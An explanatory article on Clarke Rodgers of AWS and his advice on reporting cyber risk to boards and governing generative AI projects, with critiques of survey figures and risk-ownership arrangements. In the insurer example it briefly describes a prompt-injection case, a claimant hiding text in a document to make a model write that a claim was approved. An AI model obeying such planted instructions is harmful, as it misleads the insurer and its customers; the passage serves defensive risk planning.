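# Clarke Rodgers on how executives and boards should govern generative AI risk

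## Clarke Rodgers's background and his advice on reporting cyber risk to boards

Clarke Rodgers is a security executive at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power, storage and software to other organisations. He advises senior executives at AWS's customers on security, risk and compliance. Much of that work now concerns generative AI, which produces text, images, code or other content in response to instructions. Executives want to know which AI projects to allow, who should be accountable for them and what to tell the board. Rodgers's answers draw on advice about cyber risk that he published before most companies had generative AI projects.

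Rodgers served in the US Marines, attended the University of North Carolina at Charlotte and went into IT operations and security. According to his AWS profile page, *Clarke Rodgers*, he became chief information security officer (CISO), the executive responsible for a company's security programme, at Velogica. Velogica was part of SCOR Global Life Americas, a life reinsurer, which is a company that insures life insurers. In 2015 he oversaw the move of the whole division onto AWS. Security requirements kept some companies out of the cloud at the time, but his division moved because it wanted a SOC 2 report, in which an outside auditor examines how a service company protects its customers' data. The division got the report, and AWS says the division's systems also became more available and cheaper to run.

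That is a vendor's account of its own product and should be weighed accordingly, but it does explain Rodgers's outlook. He believes that most organisations can be more secure in the cloud than in their own data centres, and he has worked since 2016 for AWS, which sells cloud services. He joined as an enterprise strategist, advising executives, and later became a director of enterprise strategy. By September 2025 he was in AWS's Office of the CISO, and *High Performing Security Teams in the AI Era*, an AWS podcast episode from March 2026, gives his title there as senior principal.

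### Board, management and CISO

A board of directors oversees a company's management but does not run the company day to day. The *Director's Handbook on Cyber-Risk Oversight* (2026), published by the National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), a US membership body, applies this division to security. The board decides with management how much cyber risk the company will accept. Management turns that decision into controls, budgets and procedures, and reports to the board on how they are working.

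The CISO is part of management but has to report to the board, which can be uncomfortable because an honest report may embarrass the CISO's colleagues or boss. The NACD therefore wants boards to hear from the CISO directly and without a filter. Under the UK government's *Cyber Governance Code of Practice* (2025), directors' duties include regular dialogue with the CISO and formal reporting at least every quarter.

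The way security is reported to boards varies far more than the codes suggest. In *CxO Insight*, Rodgers describes CISOs who meet the board every quarter and have the audit committee members' mobile numbers. At the other extreme, security gets five minutes in someone else's technology presentation to directors who "could not be less interested in IT". He writes that most companies fall somewhere in between.

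### A record made mostly of conversations

Readers have to piece together Rodgers's position on boards and generative AI. His author page on AWS's executive blog lists nine posts, on subjects from encryption to security culture, but none is mainly about boards and generative AI. His author page on AWS's security blog lists one post, about the company's 2023 conference. AWS's list of security posts includes an article for boards, *Overseeing AI Risk in a Rapidly Changing Landscape*, but neither of his author pages lists it.

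The remaining material is his early advice on board reporting, a 2024 report on generative AI security that he wrote with colleagues at AWS and IBM, and many interviews. His profile page lists 36 videos, 22 podcasts and five blog posts, though some conversations appear as both video and podcast. Rodgers asks the questions in most of the interviews. In AWS's *Conversations with Security Leaders*, he explains that he started the series because customers kept asking him how AWS handles its own security.

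The interview format makes it easy to credit Rodgers with his guests' views. In AWS's *The Business of Security*, for example, he asks Chris Betz, then AWS's CISO, how to report cyber risk to a board. Betz replies that he has never seen two companies do it the same way and that a CISO must first learn who the directors are. Rodgers agrees with much of this, but the answer is Betz's. AWS's *6 Questions Every Board Should Ask Their CISO* is unsigned, so it should not be attributed to Rodgers either. He does answer the questions himself in an interview that theCUBE (2025), a technology broadcaster, recorded at a conference of the security company CrowdStrike.

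### The five tips

*CxO Insight: Reporting Cybersecurity to the Board* is Rodgers's own work and his fullest statement on the subject. AWS's year-end list, *Enterprise Strategy Blog 2021* (2021), gives the post's date as 28 December 2021, eleven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Rodgers bases his advice on customer meetings, of which each member of his team held 100 to 200 a year, and offers it as a guide to most situations, but not all. He did not measure whether boards that received better reports made better decisions. None of the five tips requires an AWS product, so this part of his advice is the least tied to his employer's sales.

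Rodgers would open a board meeting with something the business wanted and explain how security helped. He would not open with patching rates, vulnerability scans or how fast a team clears its backlog, though these matter to the people running the security programme. In his example, a programme cut the repair work in one business unit by some percentage, so the unit shipped certain features early, and the CISO now plans to extend the programme to the other units.

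Rodgers advises CISOs to describe cyber risk in the categories directors already use, which are financial, operational, reputational and concentration risk. Concentration risk is the danger of depending too heavily on one supplier or customer. He advises leaving the names of vulnerabilities and hacking groups to the security team.

Boards also ask how the company compares with its competitors. Rodgers notes that one can object to the question, but CISOs will be asked it anyway and need a common measure to answer it. He suggests aligning the security programme with a published standard, such as ISO 27001 or the cybersecurity framework of the US standards agency NIST, even where no regulator requires it. Industry groups that share threat information can also help a company learn about its peers.

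Rodgers's remaining two tips for CISOs are to find out who their directors are, what they did before and which other boards they sit on, and then to meet them outside the formal schedule. One CISO he knew called a counterpart at a competitor to ask how best to deal with a director the two companies shared. Another regularly texted with the head of the audit committee. Between meetings, which may come only once a year, Rodgers suggests emailing a newsletter with relevant incidents from the industry, progress on internal projects and some praise for staff who have earned it. He calls this "security marketing".

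Little of this was new in 2021. ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure IT systems, had recently issued a white paper on linking cyber risk to business objectives in board reports. That June, the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance had published *Principles for Board Governance of Cyber Risk* (2021), a joint statement by the World Economic Forum, the NACD and the Internet Security Alliance. Rodgers's contribution was to write out what a CISO might say.

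### 325 servers, or X% of revenue

His best-known illustration gives the same bad news twice.

| Part of the message | Technical version | Business version |
|---|---|---|
| What is at stake | 325 Linux servers | Up to X% of Business Unit A's revenue or customer growth next quarter |
| Cause | The unit did not patch them last quarter | The unit has items in its security backlog |
| Threat | A "zero day" that could let attackers take the servers over | Crime syndicates are exploiting one of those items now |
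| Remedy | The security team might be able to help | The team can put a couple of temporary protections in place |
| Request | Money | Unplanned funding or work |

Rodgers recommends the business version, which is better for most directors because it shows them what they could lose and by when, and gives them something to decide. With the technical version, they have to judge for themselves whether 325 servers is a lot.

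The translation, though, omits whether a fix was available. Strictly speaking, a zero day is a flaw that attackers know about before the software's maker has issued a fix. If Unit A faces a true zero day, last quarter's patching would not have fixed it, and the unit's managers are less to blame than either version implies. If a fix did exist and the unit ignored it for three months, the board has a management problem as well as a technical one. A director who hears only about "items in the backlog" cannot tell these cases apart and has no reason to ask.

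Rodgers also leaves the percentage as X and does not explain how to calculate it. If an attack would stop the unit's sales for 18 days of a 90-day quarter, the loss would be 20% of the quarter's revenue, and the CISO could truthfully say "up to 20%". But if the chance of such an attack during the quarter is 5%, the expected loss is 0.05 × 20%, or 1%. A board might well pay to repair the same servers after hearing one figure and postpone the repair after hearing the other. The 5% is also a guess. If the chance is anywhere between 1% and 20%, the expected loss is between 0.2% and 4% of revenue, and a single percentage would not show this twentyfold range.

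Betz took this worry further when talking to Rodgers in AWS's interview *Invisible Security with AWS*. He argued that a company making a financial bet knows roughly how large the bet is and can start small and learn from the result, whereas security risk comes from many small decisions by individual engineers. A minor slip can have enormous consequences, and a choice made five years ago can cause trouble without warning, which Betz compared to an asteroid. He suggested that directors ask where the CISO sees more or less risk, and whether the company knows where its data and systems are.

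The NACD disagrees and wants management to model the financial effect of possible incidents, with probable losses and a distribution of likelihoods. A distribution is less misleading than a single percentage because it shows the spread. But it still depends on an estimate of how often rare events happen, and Betz argues that companies get few chances to check that estimate.

Rodgers partly addresses the loss of detail by putting the security metrics in an appendix for directors who want them. That works only if somebody reads the appendix and knows what to look for. The NACD and the UK government both ask for more. The NACD's model is a dashboard that the board reviews at least quarterly. It includes the state of known vulnerabilities, which Rodgers would move to the appendix. Under the UK code, directors set the metrics and agree a tolerance for each. The NACD also tells directors to check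 management's reports against outside evidence, which matters more when the CISO has chosen which facts to lead with.

A CISO can combine the two versions. A report could state that 325 of the unit's servers have a flaw criminals are already exploiting, whether a fix exists, how long an attack might halt sales, and how unsure the security team is about the odds. That takes perhaps twenty seconds to say, and any director can follow it.

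Survey evidence suggests that the underlying problem Rodgers described in 2021 had not gone away by 2025. In NACD surveys that year, 43% of public-company directors and 56% of private-company directors said that improving management's cyber-risk reporting was very or extremely important for the coming year. The samples were small, at 158 and 85 directors respectively, and the question was about priorities, so the figures don't show which style of report works.

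### Different units, different tolerances

In his advice on statistics, Rodgers says that business units can differ in their risk tolerance, meaning how much risk of a given kind they are willing to accept, and that a CISO has to understand those differences and explain them to the board. For example, an hour's outage might be a serious incident for a company's payments business but a nuisance for a small team testing a new shopping app. A single company-wide figure for unpatched servers would not reflect that difference.

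The point also counts against his own example of a security programme that succeeds in one unit and is then extended to all the others, "where we expect similar outcomes". If units differ, he needs to give a reason for expecting similar outcomes.

A board can let units' risk tolerances diverge only so far, because units share networks, suppliers and a brand. A risk that the app team accepts may also affect the payments business. The UK code makes directors responsible for defining the organisation's overall appetite for cyber risk. Rodgers's advice is most sensibly read as meaning that units may differ within that overall appetite, and that the CISO should tell the board when one unit's choice exposes another.

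### What carries over to AI projects

Rodgers's advice to use plain business language applies to AI unchanged. He was still making the case for it in 2025, when he told theCUBE that security teams should see higher revenue and more customers as goals they share with the rest of the company. His advice to get to know the directors also applies, and may matter more now. The NACD reports that AI is a routine agenda item for 62% of public-company boards, more than double the share in 2023, but few boards have assessed AI risks or made a committee responsible for them.

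In 2021 a CISO could measure a security programme against ISO 27001, but Rodgers could not extend his advice on standards to AI until ISO 42001, the international standard for managing AI systems, came out in December 2023. He now cites AWS's certification under it as a sign of disciplined governance. Certification shows that an organisation has a process for managing AI, but not that a particular chatbot gives accurate answers. A board that wants to compare its AI projects with a competitor's will need other evidence as well.

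Statistics are the hardest part to apply to generative AI. A security team can count its servers and tell which are patched, but it cannot easily count shadow AI, the tools employees use without their organisation's approval or knowledge, so any percentage it reports lacks a reliable denominator. There is also no equivalent of a patched server for a model that sometimes invents facts. The closest measure is its error rate on a defined task, and somebody has to define the task and decide what rate is acceptable.

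Some companies have begun to build measures of this kind. Markovic (2026), in *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance*, describes an AWS study based on interviews with 154 executives at 128 organisations. At Bradesco, a Brazilian bank, the chief data officer built a classification tree that sorts each proposed use of AI by whether it touches personal data, whether it works in real time or in batches, and whether a person has to remain involved. Each combination has a risk level and a set of required controls. A CISO could report how many projects sit at each level and how many lack their required controls, figures that directors would understand without further explanation. Few companies seem ready to produce such figures. In an AWS-commissioned survey of European businesses, more than half used AI, but only 24% had a documented approach to using it responsibly and 10% had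 a data governance strategy. AWS sells services to companies that lack these, but the gap is wide enough to take seriously.

The speed of AI work is the biggest challenge to Rodgers's 2021 advice. His newsletter can still keep directors informed between meetings, but it can't approve projects. Some organisations in the AWS study were putting AI work that takes days through reviews designed for six-month IT programmes. When a two-week experiment had to wait a month for approval, some teams stopped asking. Comparing how long projects wait for a decision with how long the work takes would give a board early warning that its own rules are producing shadow AI.

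## The 2024 survey and the argument over speed and security

AI teams may go around the rules if approval is slow, but approving projects quickly can let some through unchecked. The main figures behind Rodgers's advice on this trade-off come from *Securing generative AI*, a report the IBM Institute for Business Value published in May 2024. Rodgers wrote it with Moumita Saha of AWS and with Dimple Ahluwalia, Kevin Skapinetz and Gerald Parham of IBM.

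The institute, IBM's think tank, worked with the research firm Oxford Economics to survey 200 US-based executives in the third quarter of 2023. They included chief executives, CISOs, chief information officers and chief data officers, in industries from banking to oil and gas. Of the executives, 82% said that secure and trustworthy AI was essential to their business's success, yet only 24% of their generative AI projects had a component to secure them. "Nearly 70%" put innovation before security. IBM's *Enterprises' best bet for the future* (2024), Ahluwalia's announcement of the report, gives the figure as 69%.

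### What the figures support

If all 200 executives answered both questions, at least 51% held both views, because 82 + 69 − 100 = 51. An executive can, without contradiction, think security essential and still fund the new product first, although Ahluwalia calls this a disconnect. Many respondents also seem to have known the risk. McCurdy (2023), writing for IBM about what was probably the same survey, reports that 96% thought adopting generative AI made a security breach likely at their organisation within three years.

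The researchers surveyed only people who knew generative AI at least moderately well, had some involvement in security spending and worked for organisations piloting or implementing it. The results therefore describe early adopters in 2023, and it's hard to tell whether those companies were more careless than others or better prepared. Because the sample wasn't random, the usual margin of error for 200 people, about six percentage points either way on a result of 70%, doesn't apply.

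The 24% is harder to interpret because it is a share of projects, not people, and the report does not explain how the researchers combined the answers. If one company has secured both of its projects and another has secured none of its 50, the average of their rates is 50%, but only 4% of the 52 projects are secure.

The 24% figure is also a forecast in IBM Institute for Business Value's *Der CEO-Leitfaden zur generativen KI*, the German edition of an October 2023 guide for chief executives. There it is the share of projects that "will include a cybersecurity component within the next six months". The guide and the 2024 report appear to use the same survey, since each describes questioning 200 US executives with Oxford Economics at about the same time, and several percentages match. If so, the 2024 report presented a forecast published seven months earlier as a description of current projects,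 without new interviews.

Later versions made the claim stronger still. The report states both that 24% of projects "have a component to secure the initiatives" and that 24% "are being secured". AWS's *Securing Generative AI*, a web page promoting the report, described security as a weak point in 76% of initiatives. For a podcast with Rodgers and two IBM guests, AWS went further and wrote that 76% of projects "aren't being secured". TechTarget (2024) reported the 24% as a share of respondents rather than of projects.

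A project with no security component of its own may still be protected by the company's login system, encryption and network monitoring. If it runs on an AI product bought from a supplier, the supplier also protects the model and the infrastructure. These controls may not be enough, particularly against attacks aimed at AI models.

Both sponsors stood to gain from an alarming number. AWS sells cloud security tools, and IBM sells security consulting and is an AWS partner. VentureBeat's *What will it take to secure generative AI?* reported that IBM also launched a service for testing the security of AI systems on the day the report came out. One of the report's headline findings is that organisations turn to outside products and partners for over 90% of their generative AI security needs. But that figure came from a question about how they were "enabling generative AI for security capabilities",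 which mainly concerns using AI in security work rather than protecting AI projects.

The survey is reasonable evidence that many early adopters put innovation ahead of security in 2023, but poor evidence that three-quarters of their projects had no protection.

### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), 64% of respondents' organisations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deployment, up from 37% a year earlier in *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025* (2025). The rise of 27 points is far too large to be chance, but some of it could reflect a different mix of respondents, as the survey grew from 321 qualified participants to 804.

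Comparing the 64% with IBM's 24% doesn't show progress either, because the World Economic Forum asked whether an organisation had a process, not how many projects had been through it. A company could answer yes and still have dozens of unchecked projects, and many probably do. AthensCEO's *New IBM Study Finds CIOs & CTOs Face Growing AI Control Gap* (2026) describes an IBM survey of 2,000 technology executives in which 70% said that teams across the business were deploying technology faster than the IT department could track, and 77% of organisations reported that AI adoption was outpacing governance. The 24% is also doubtful if executives don't know how many projects they have.

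The pressure for speed does not seem to have eased. THE Journal's *AI Adoption Forces Trade-Off Between Speed and Identity Security* (2026) reports that the security company Delinea found 90% of organisations were pressing their security teams to loosen identity controls for AI, meaning the rules on who or what can log in and reach data. Another security company, BlackFog, commissioned a survey of 2,000 employees at British and American firms with more than 500 staff. *Shadow AI Threats Grow* (BlackFog, 2026) reports that 69% of those at president or C-level put speed ahead of privacy or security. The match with IBM's 69% is a coincidence, since the surveys had different questions and respondents. Delinea and BlackFog both sell products for the problems they describe, so the precise percentages deserve less trust than the general direction.

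### "Yes, but" and the good no

Ahluwalia and Rodgers both compare generative AI with the early years of the cloud, but they emphasise different mistakes. Ahluwalia told VentureBeat that companies had rushed into the cloud, often without proper security oversight, and were doing the same with generative AI. In TechTarget's *AWS on why CISOs should track 'the metric of no'*, Rodgers recalls CISOs who refused to allow the cloud. Employees went around them, and the CISOs then had to secure systems they hadn't known about. On his account, refusal can lead to unsecured projects, so CISOs should not reject generative AI outright.

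BlackFog's survey gives him some support. It found that 63% of employees thought it acceptable to use AI tools without IT oversight if the company offered no approved option. But approving a tool doesn't solve the problem by itself. In the same survey, 34% admitted using free versions of tools their company had approved, and these versions may lack the paid version's protections.

Rodgers's alternative is the CISO who answers "Yes, but". In SiliconANGLE's *How building a security culture at AWS aims to drive trust* (2024), he describes CISOs who will support whatever the business wants to build, as long as it understands the risks and the protections needed. But Techstrong TV's *Saying No to Insecure IT Projects with AWS's Clarke Rodgers* (February 2024) summarises his view that "no" remains the most powerful tool in security when a project is fundamentally insecure. The two positions are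 compatible if the CISO accepts the technology but turns down particular projects.

He calls justified refusals "good noes". A project might exceed the company's appetite for risk, or the company might lack the technical controls or security culture to support it. In his example, releasing a product worth $10 million without those protections might turn that value into "a negative $10 million".

Suppose a serious breach has a 30% chance of happening and would cost $20 million, turning the $10 million gain into a $10 million loss. Releasing the product as it stands is then worth 10 − (0.3 × 20), or $4 million on average, and a flat refusal would give up that amount. If a $1 million control cuts the chance of a breach to 5%, the product is worth 10 − 1 − (0.05 × 20), or $8 million, so "Yes, but" is the best answer. It would not be the best answer if the control barely reduced the risk or took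 so long to build that a competitor won the market. An average is also a poor guide when one breach could bankrupt the company or when customers would bear most of the harm.

A harder problem is that the team may launch on time and never build the protections that come after the "but", in which case the CISO has in practice just said yes. The conditions need a deadline and somebody with the power to stop the launch, and Rodgers's phrase includes neither.

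Rodgers wants CISOs to count their refusals, which he calls "the metric of no". Leaders could then see which missing controls keep blocking projects, and where money or training could make approval possible. The idea is useful, but the count is easy to misread. If a security team refuses 10 of 40 requests in one quarter and 5 of 20 in the next, refusals have halved, but the refusal rate is still 25%, and another 20 projects may have gone ahead without review. A CISO under pressure to lower the count could also just approve more requests. Reporting requests, refusals and unmet conditions together would be safer.

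Adam Selipsky, then AWS's chief executive, gave Rodgers a similar answer in AWS's *Adam Selipsky on Security Culture, Gen AI, and Customer-Obsessed Decision Making*. He wanted CISOs to find ways to say yes while protecting customers' security. He thought a smart chief executive would take a CISO's rare refusals very seriously. He compared such a refusal to pulling the Andon cord, which lets a factory worker stop the production line when something is wrong. Rarity alone doesn't give a refusal this weight, though, because a CISO who is afraid to object will also rarely say no.

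Selipsky also argued that customers should expect "exactly the same level of security" from generative AI as from any other service. He said nobody would buy a database whose maker promised to add security in version two, yet some early chatbots had launched with no real security model, and many companies banned them. He then presented Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models, as being as secure as everything else AWS sells, so the argument was also a sales pitch. The standard is still a sound minimum, because a customer's data needs the same protection whichever program handles it.

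This need not conflict with the 2024 survey, in which 81% of executives said generative AI needed a fundamentally new model of security governance. The same standard can require different checks for different systems. Rodgers and his co-authors list threats such as prompt injection, in which an attacker manipulates a model into doing something its developers did not intend. A company could hold its chatbot and its payroll system to the same standard of confidentiality and still need an extra test for the chatbot.

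### Does security make a business faster?

In September 2025 Rodgers described the balance between speed and security differently, telling theCUBE that security teams should set out what has to be done and then give people "controlled reins" to experiment. He also made the stronger claim that good security speeds a business up.

The mechanism is plausible. In the process Rodgers wants to replace, developers finish a feature and the security team scans it just before release. The scan finds critical flaws, the release stops and the product manager complains to the chief executive. Rodgers would move the checks into the pipeline, the series of automated steps that turns new code into a finished release. Developers would start from hardened images, which are ready-made system setups with secure settings. They would find mistakes soon after writing the code, with fewer surprises just before release.

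Guardrails are automatic limits on what a user, developer or AI system can do. Rodgers's example for generative AI was Bedrock Guardrails, an AWS product that can remove personal information and check for invented answers. A team that can rely on these limits may not have to negotiate the same protections for every experiment.

Whether this saves time depends on how often late checks cause delays. If a team has 20 releases a quarter and late scans block five of them for eight days each, it loses 40 days. Automated checks that add half a day to every release would take 10 days, so the team would save 30 if they caught all the flaws. But if late scans block only one release, the team loses just eight days, and the automated checks would slow it down. Building the pipeline and dealing with false alarms also take time. The World Economic Forum also warns that too many controls can create friction.

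Rodgers hasn't supplied the numbers that would settle this. When theCUBE's Dave Vellante asked for proof points from Amazon or its customers, Rodgers explained the mechanism and described Bedrock Guardrails but gave no figures for release times. AWS sponsored that interview and the 2024 "Yes, but" interview. According to SiliconANGLE's *AWS bets on risk-based cybersecurity to balance control and agility* (2025), sponsors have no editorial control. Still, the claim is part of Amazon's marketing. The company calls security a "business enabler" and wants customers' security teams to become the "Department of Yes".

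The 2024 report does include a case of faster work at EVERSANA, which provides commercial services to drug makers. EVERSANA set out with AWS to automate medical, legal and regulatory reviews of content. According to the report, the company's approach cut critical processes from months to weeks, and EVERSANA expected approvals to take only days once the reviews were automated. But the case is about using AI to speed up reviews, so it doesn't show that security checks sped up an AI project.

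No independent study from 2025 or 2026 seems to measure whether built-in security checks or guardrails make companies deliver faster. The closest is a study from the DORA research programme at Google, which competes with AWS in cloud services. *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025) drew on nearly 5,000 survey responses from technology professionals and concluded that AI amplifies an organisation's existing strengths and weaknesses. According to cusy's summary of the study, *DORA Report 2025*, teams that used AI delivered more software, but their releases were less stable.

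This finding gives Rodgers's argument some indirect support. If AI lets developers produce code faster than they can test it, automated checks should be more valuable than before. But the finding is about AI use and instability, which is different from insecurity, and it doesn't show what effect security controls have.

A company could test the claim by introducing the new pipeline in some business units before others and comparing how long releases take, how many fail and how many security flaws are found afterwards. AWS and its larger customers are well placed to publish such figures. Until someone does, a CISO who promises the board faster delivery is predicting it without that evidence.

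## Who owns the risk and what leaders should ask about an AI project

A CISO who answers "Yes, but" to an AI project is setting conditions, which should depend on where the AI comes from. In their 2024 report for the IBM Institute for Business Value, Rodgers and his co-authors describe three ways a company can adopt generative AI. It can use a finished application, build its own on a provider's model, or train a model itself.

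The authors apply an idea from cloud computing to all three. Under shared responsibility, the provider and the customer each secure part of the system. Matt Garman, AWS's chief executive, told Rodgers in AWS's *Security is in Our DNA* (2025) that cloud customers don't have to worry about the security of AWS's data centres, but do have to protect their own applications, accounts and encryption keys.

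| Route | Provider secures | Customer secures | Questions for leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished application, such as ChatGPT or the AI features in Microsoft 365 | Training data, model and infrastructure | How staff use it and what data they enter | Which company data may staff enter? What will the provider do with prompts and answers, and will it claim to own them? Which risks are ours to manage? Can we monitor use? |
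| Own application on a provider's model | Part of the infrastructure | The application, any data used to adapt the model, its connections to other software and its behaviour in use | What new attacks are possible? Has anyone tested the model for vulnerabilities? How do we protect the data and connections? Who has access? How will we notice odd behaviour? Are we complying with the law? |
| Own model | Any infrastructure the company rents | Everything else, including all the training data and the model | Is our data security strong enough? How safe is the software we build on? Do supplier contracts cover vulnerabilities? |

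The list for a company's own model is the shortest only because it adds to the list above it.

### An insurer's letters

A hypothetical insurer wants AI to draft 2,000 letters a week telling customers its decisions on their claims. The quickest way is to buy a ready-made assistant and let claims handlers paste in their notes. The insurer would then have to decide whether those notes may include medical details, check how long the provider keeps the notes, and control who has an account.

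Some handlers have probably started already, with whatever chatbot they use at home. Rodgers and his co-authors see two dangers in this shadow AI. Customer data may end up in the provider's next model or leak in a breach, and the security team can't assess a tool it doesn't know about. They cite a study in which 41% of employees had acquired, modified or created technology without the IT team's knowledge, a share its authors expected to reach 75% within three years. That figure covers all technology, so it shows the habit is common but doesn't measure shadow AI.

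Suppose the insurer instead builds a letter-writing tool on a provider's model. It connects the tool to its claims system and fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on 50,000 old letters. If 2% of them quote outdated policy terms, the insurer trains the model on 1,000 bad examples, and the provider has no way of knowing. The insurer must also ensure that each handler can access only the right claims. A claimant might even hide text in an uploaded document instructing the model to write that the claim has been approved. AWS sells Bedrock for building tools this way, but the authors say that doing so considerably increases the customer's duties.

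If the insurer trains its own model, it has to protect its whole claims archive and check the layers of outside software the model depends on. Attackers can sometimes prompt a model in ways that reveal its training data, so customers' medical histories could leak. The report describes this route as one for a few large organisations "with deep pockets", and it seems hard to justify just for writing letters.

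### The action guide

The report ends with a four-step guide: assess, implement, monitor and educate. A company first finds out where it already uses AI, through which suppliers and for whom, then quantifies the risks. It also checks its basic security and decides where outside partners should help. IBM and AWS stand to profit from the advice about partners. To implement, the company sets up AI governance with its business units and its risk, data and security teams, builds in security from the design stage and controls access to the AI systems. Monitoring includes regular audits and test attacks on the system to find weaknesses. Education covers everyone who develops, deploys or uses the models.

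At the insurer, joint governance would bring together the head of claims, a risk manager, the person in charge of claims data and the CISO. This makes sense because each knows things the others don't. But the guide doesn't specify who decides when they disagree. If the head of claims wants to launch in March and the CISO wants two more months of testing, a committee of equals may be unable to decide. Education should also start sooner than its place at the end of the guide suggests, because a claims handler can paste customer data into a chatbot on the first day.

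### Responsibility for controls and ownership of the risk

Rodgers told TechTarget that "the business owns the risk" and decides how much of it to accept, while security staff advise and put protections in place. The insurer's CISO would therefore be responsible for access controls and tests against hidden instructions. The head of claims would decide whether the remaining risk was worth taking and answer for the result.

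This gives the decision to the person who benefits from faster letters. A CISO who owned the risk would get the blame for a bad launch and little credit for a good one, so would be tempted to refuse. But the head of claims may not understand the risk, or her bonus may depend on the launch. The insurer could deal with this by having her accept the risk in writing, with the CISO's opinion attached, and by sending any risk above an agreed level to the chief executive or the board.

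Chris Betz took a similar view when Rodgers interviewed him for AWS. He thought a security team should see its job as helping the business reach its goals securely, not as being responsible for risk. But he also wanted security leaders to hold the business to a standard both sides had set. Those two jobs can conflict, because a CISO who helped design the letter tool has a stake in seeing it launched.

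Banks handle this conflict with "three lines of defense", which Milind Dabhole and Stephen James Martin of AWS apply to generative AI in *Enabling AI adoption at scale through enterprise risk management framework*. Business leaders make the decisions and manage the risks, risk and compliance staff oversee them, and internal auditors check the work independently.

Ownership inside AWS goes further. In AWS's *The CEO's Role in Security Leadership*, Adam Selipsky told Rodgers that the teams behind services such as Bedrock fully own their security, and that a service's general manager leads the response when something goes wrong. Rodgers praised this "single path of ownership". He said many AWS customers separate responsibility for security from responsibility for the product and its profits, which sometimes causes problems. The insurer's head of claims can own the risk, but unlike AWS's general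 managers, she has no engineers who can fix a flaw, so she still needs the security team to own many of the controls.

### AWS's weekly meeting and quarterly reviews

AWS's chief executive and CISO hold a weekly security meeting. Selipsky told Rodgers that they review the past week's two or three most important issues with the security staff and service teams involved. Each issue has a written summary, checked in advance, of the current position and next steps. Garman, who succeeded Selipsky, said nearly all the issues are near misses. The leaders debate what to do and may then pass the lesson on to 50 or 100 other teams.

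Garman doesn't want to use the meeting to punish anyone, because people who fear blame will hide problems. Amazon does put pressure on leaders, though, by comparing them with their peers in its security reports. Steve Schmidt, Amazon's chief security officer, said in the AWS panel *Adapting Security Practices to the New Threat Landscape* (2025) that this motivates leaders because they are competitive. That may be true, but a leader who expects to come last also has a reason to keep quiet about problems.

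Betz told the same panel that AWS has its own board, separate from Amazon's, which looks closely at security and related risks every quarter. Amazon's board has a three-member security subcommittee that also receives a quarterly report. In AWS's *Right-Sizing Security Across Amazon Businesses* (2025), Schmidt told Rodgers that the report has a fixed part, a part on topics the directors choose and a section on current events, which explains why an attack on another company didn't affect Amazon and which earlier investment protected it. This is a good way to show directors what security spending buys, but they also need to hear when the company avoided harm only by luck.

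These are executives' descriptions of their own company, and they don't show that the meetings reduce incidents.

### Six questions for boards

AWS also publishes six questions for boards to put to their CISO. MacLellan (2023), in *Amazon's chief security officer says these are the 6 questions every board…*, a newsletter from *Fortune*, attributed this version to Schmidt:

1. Who owns security?
2. How much of our data, hardware and software can we see?
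3. Who has access to which data, why, and for how long?
4. How do we rank our assets by importance?
5. How many layers of protection do we have?
6. How will we respond to an attack?

Schmidt's answer to the first question is the leaders of business lines and divisions who report to the chief executive. In the unsigned version on AWS's website, the question is looser: whether every employee feels a sense of ownership. Rodgers accepts both ideas. As a CISO, he put a security paragraph in every job description and had all staff accept their descriptions again, but he still wanted the business to own the risk. Schmidt's answer is more useful to a board because directors can ask for a name. At the insurer, everyone could feel responsible for the letters even if nobody had decided whether the tool was ready.

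The website version also replaces Schmidt's second question, on visibility, with one about threats. The visibility question would have been useful to a board worried about shadow AI. Schmidt told Duffer's panel that when he asks customers how many of their applications use generative AI, most rely on a count from the previous month or quarter. Amazon built a system that detects when a developer calls a generative AI model from a company laptop or production system. The system found more than 1,000 generative AI applications in use or development, which shocked senior management. Schmidt suggested that leaders ask how long the company takes to find out about a new application. A system like Amazon's would still miss an employee using a chatbot on a personal phone.

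Most of the questions assume an attacker, but a letter-writing tool can start inventing policy terms without being attacked. Touhill (2026) covers that case better in *Discussion Guide for Board Decisions on AI*, which the NACD published with the Internet Security Alliance. He suggests asking what the company will do if its AI fails or becomes unavailable, how it tests that plan, and whether its insurance covers harm to outsiders.

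### Stopping a project

Garman told Rodgers that AWS won't release a product that falls below its security standard, and Selipsky thought a CISO should sometimes call for a halt. The action guide, however, has no step for stopping a project or withdrawing a system. One of the 12 principles in *AI Governance in the Boardroom* (2025), British guidance from the Institute of Directors, is to test AI systems and remove them from use if they cause unintended harm. Another is to set up an independent review committee with members from across the company.

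*Implementing AI Governance* (Sandlin, Ludwig and van Giffen, 2025), written for the NACD, recommends that companies set the standard for success in advance, review AI pilots regularly, and decide explicitly at each review whether to continue or stop. It treats reluctance to end failing pilots as a warning sign. It gives 15–25% as an example of a realistic share of pilots to reach full use, so Rodgers's hope of turning noes into yeses needs to allow for most pilots ending. The insurer could agree before launch that the head of claims must pause the tool if more than five in 1,000 sampled letters state the wrong decision, and that the CISO can pause it for security reasons without asking her.

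### Wrong letters and unfair ones

A letter can be wrong even when every security control works. If 1% of the insurer's 2,000 weekly drafts contain a serious error and handlers catch three-quarters of those, five bad letters go out every week, or 260 a year. Checking takes 100 hours a week at three minutes a letter. The average error rate could also hide unfairness, for example if most errors affected customers who write poor English.

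Rodgers and his co-authors warn that faulty output can damage a company, but fewer than 20% of the executives they surveyed worried about liability for it. They also raise bias and responsible use for companies that build on a provider's model. But none of their four questions about finished applications is about accuracy, even though a company that buys an application can still send out the application's mistakes.

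Other AWS staff have filled much of this gap. Dabhole and Martin say poorly governed AI can lead to discrimination lawsuits, harm to customers and personal liability for executives. Mark Schwartz, an AWS enterprise strategist, proposes a four-level risk scale in AWS's *Overseeing AI Risk in a Rapidly Changing Landscape*. A frequently used internal tool with tightly limited outputs is level 1, and a customer-facing tool that can produce almost anything might be level 4. The insurer's tool would move up the scale if it began sending letters without a handler reading them. Schwartz also wants the group that oversees AI to include lawyers, human resources staff and people close to customers, which would make it broader than the joint governance in the 2024 report.

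### Committees and directors' legal duties

Chambers, the legal publisher, advises boards to ask which executive is accountable for AI and which directors or committee oversee it. Sandlin and colleagues note that many boards leave company-wide risk to an audit or risk committee, and they want the full board to receive regular updates too. In McKinsey's *The board's role in managing emerging AI risks*, Logitech's board chair, Guy Gecht, argued for technology committees, saying that a small group of the most capable people can look more closely.

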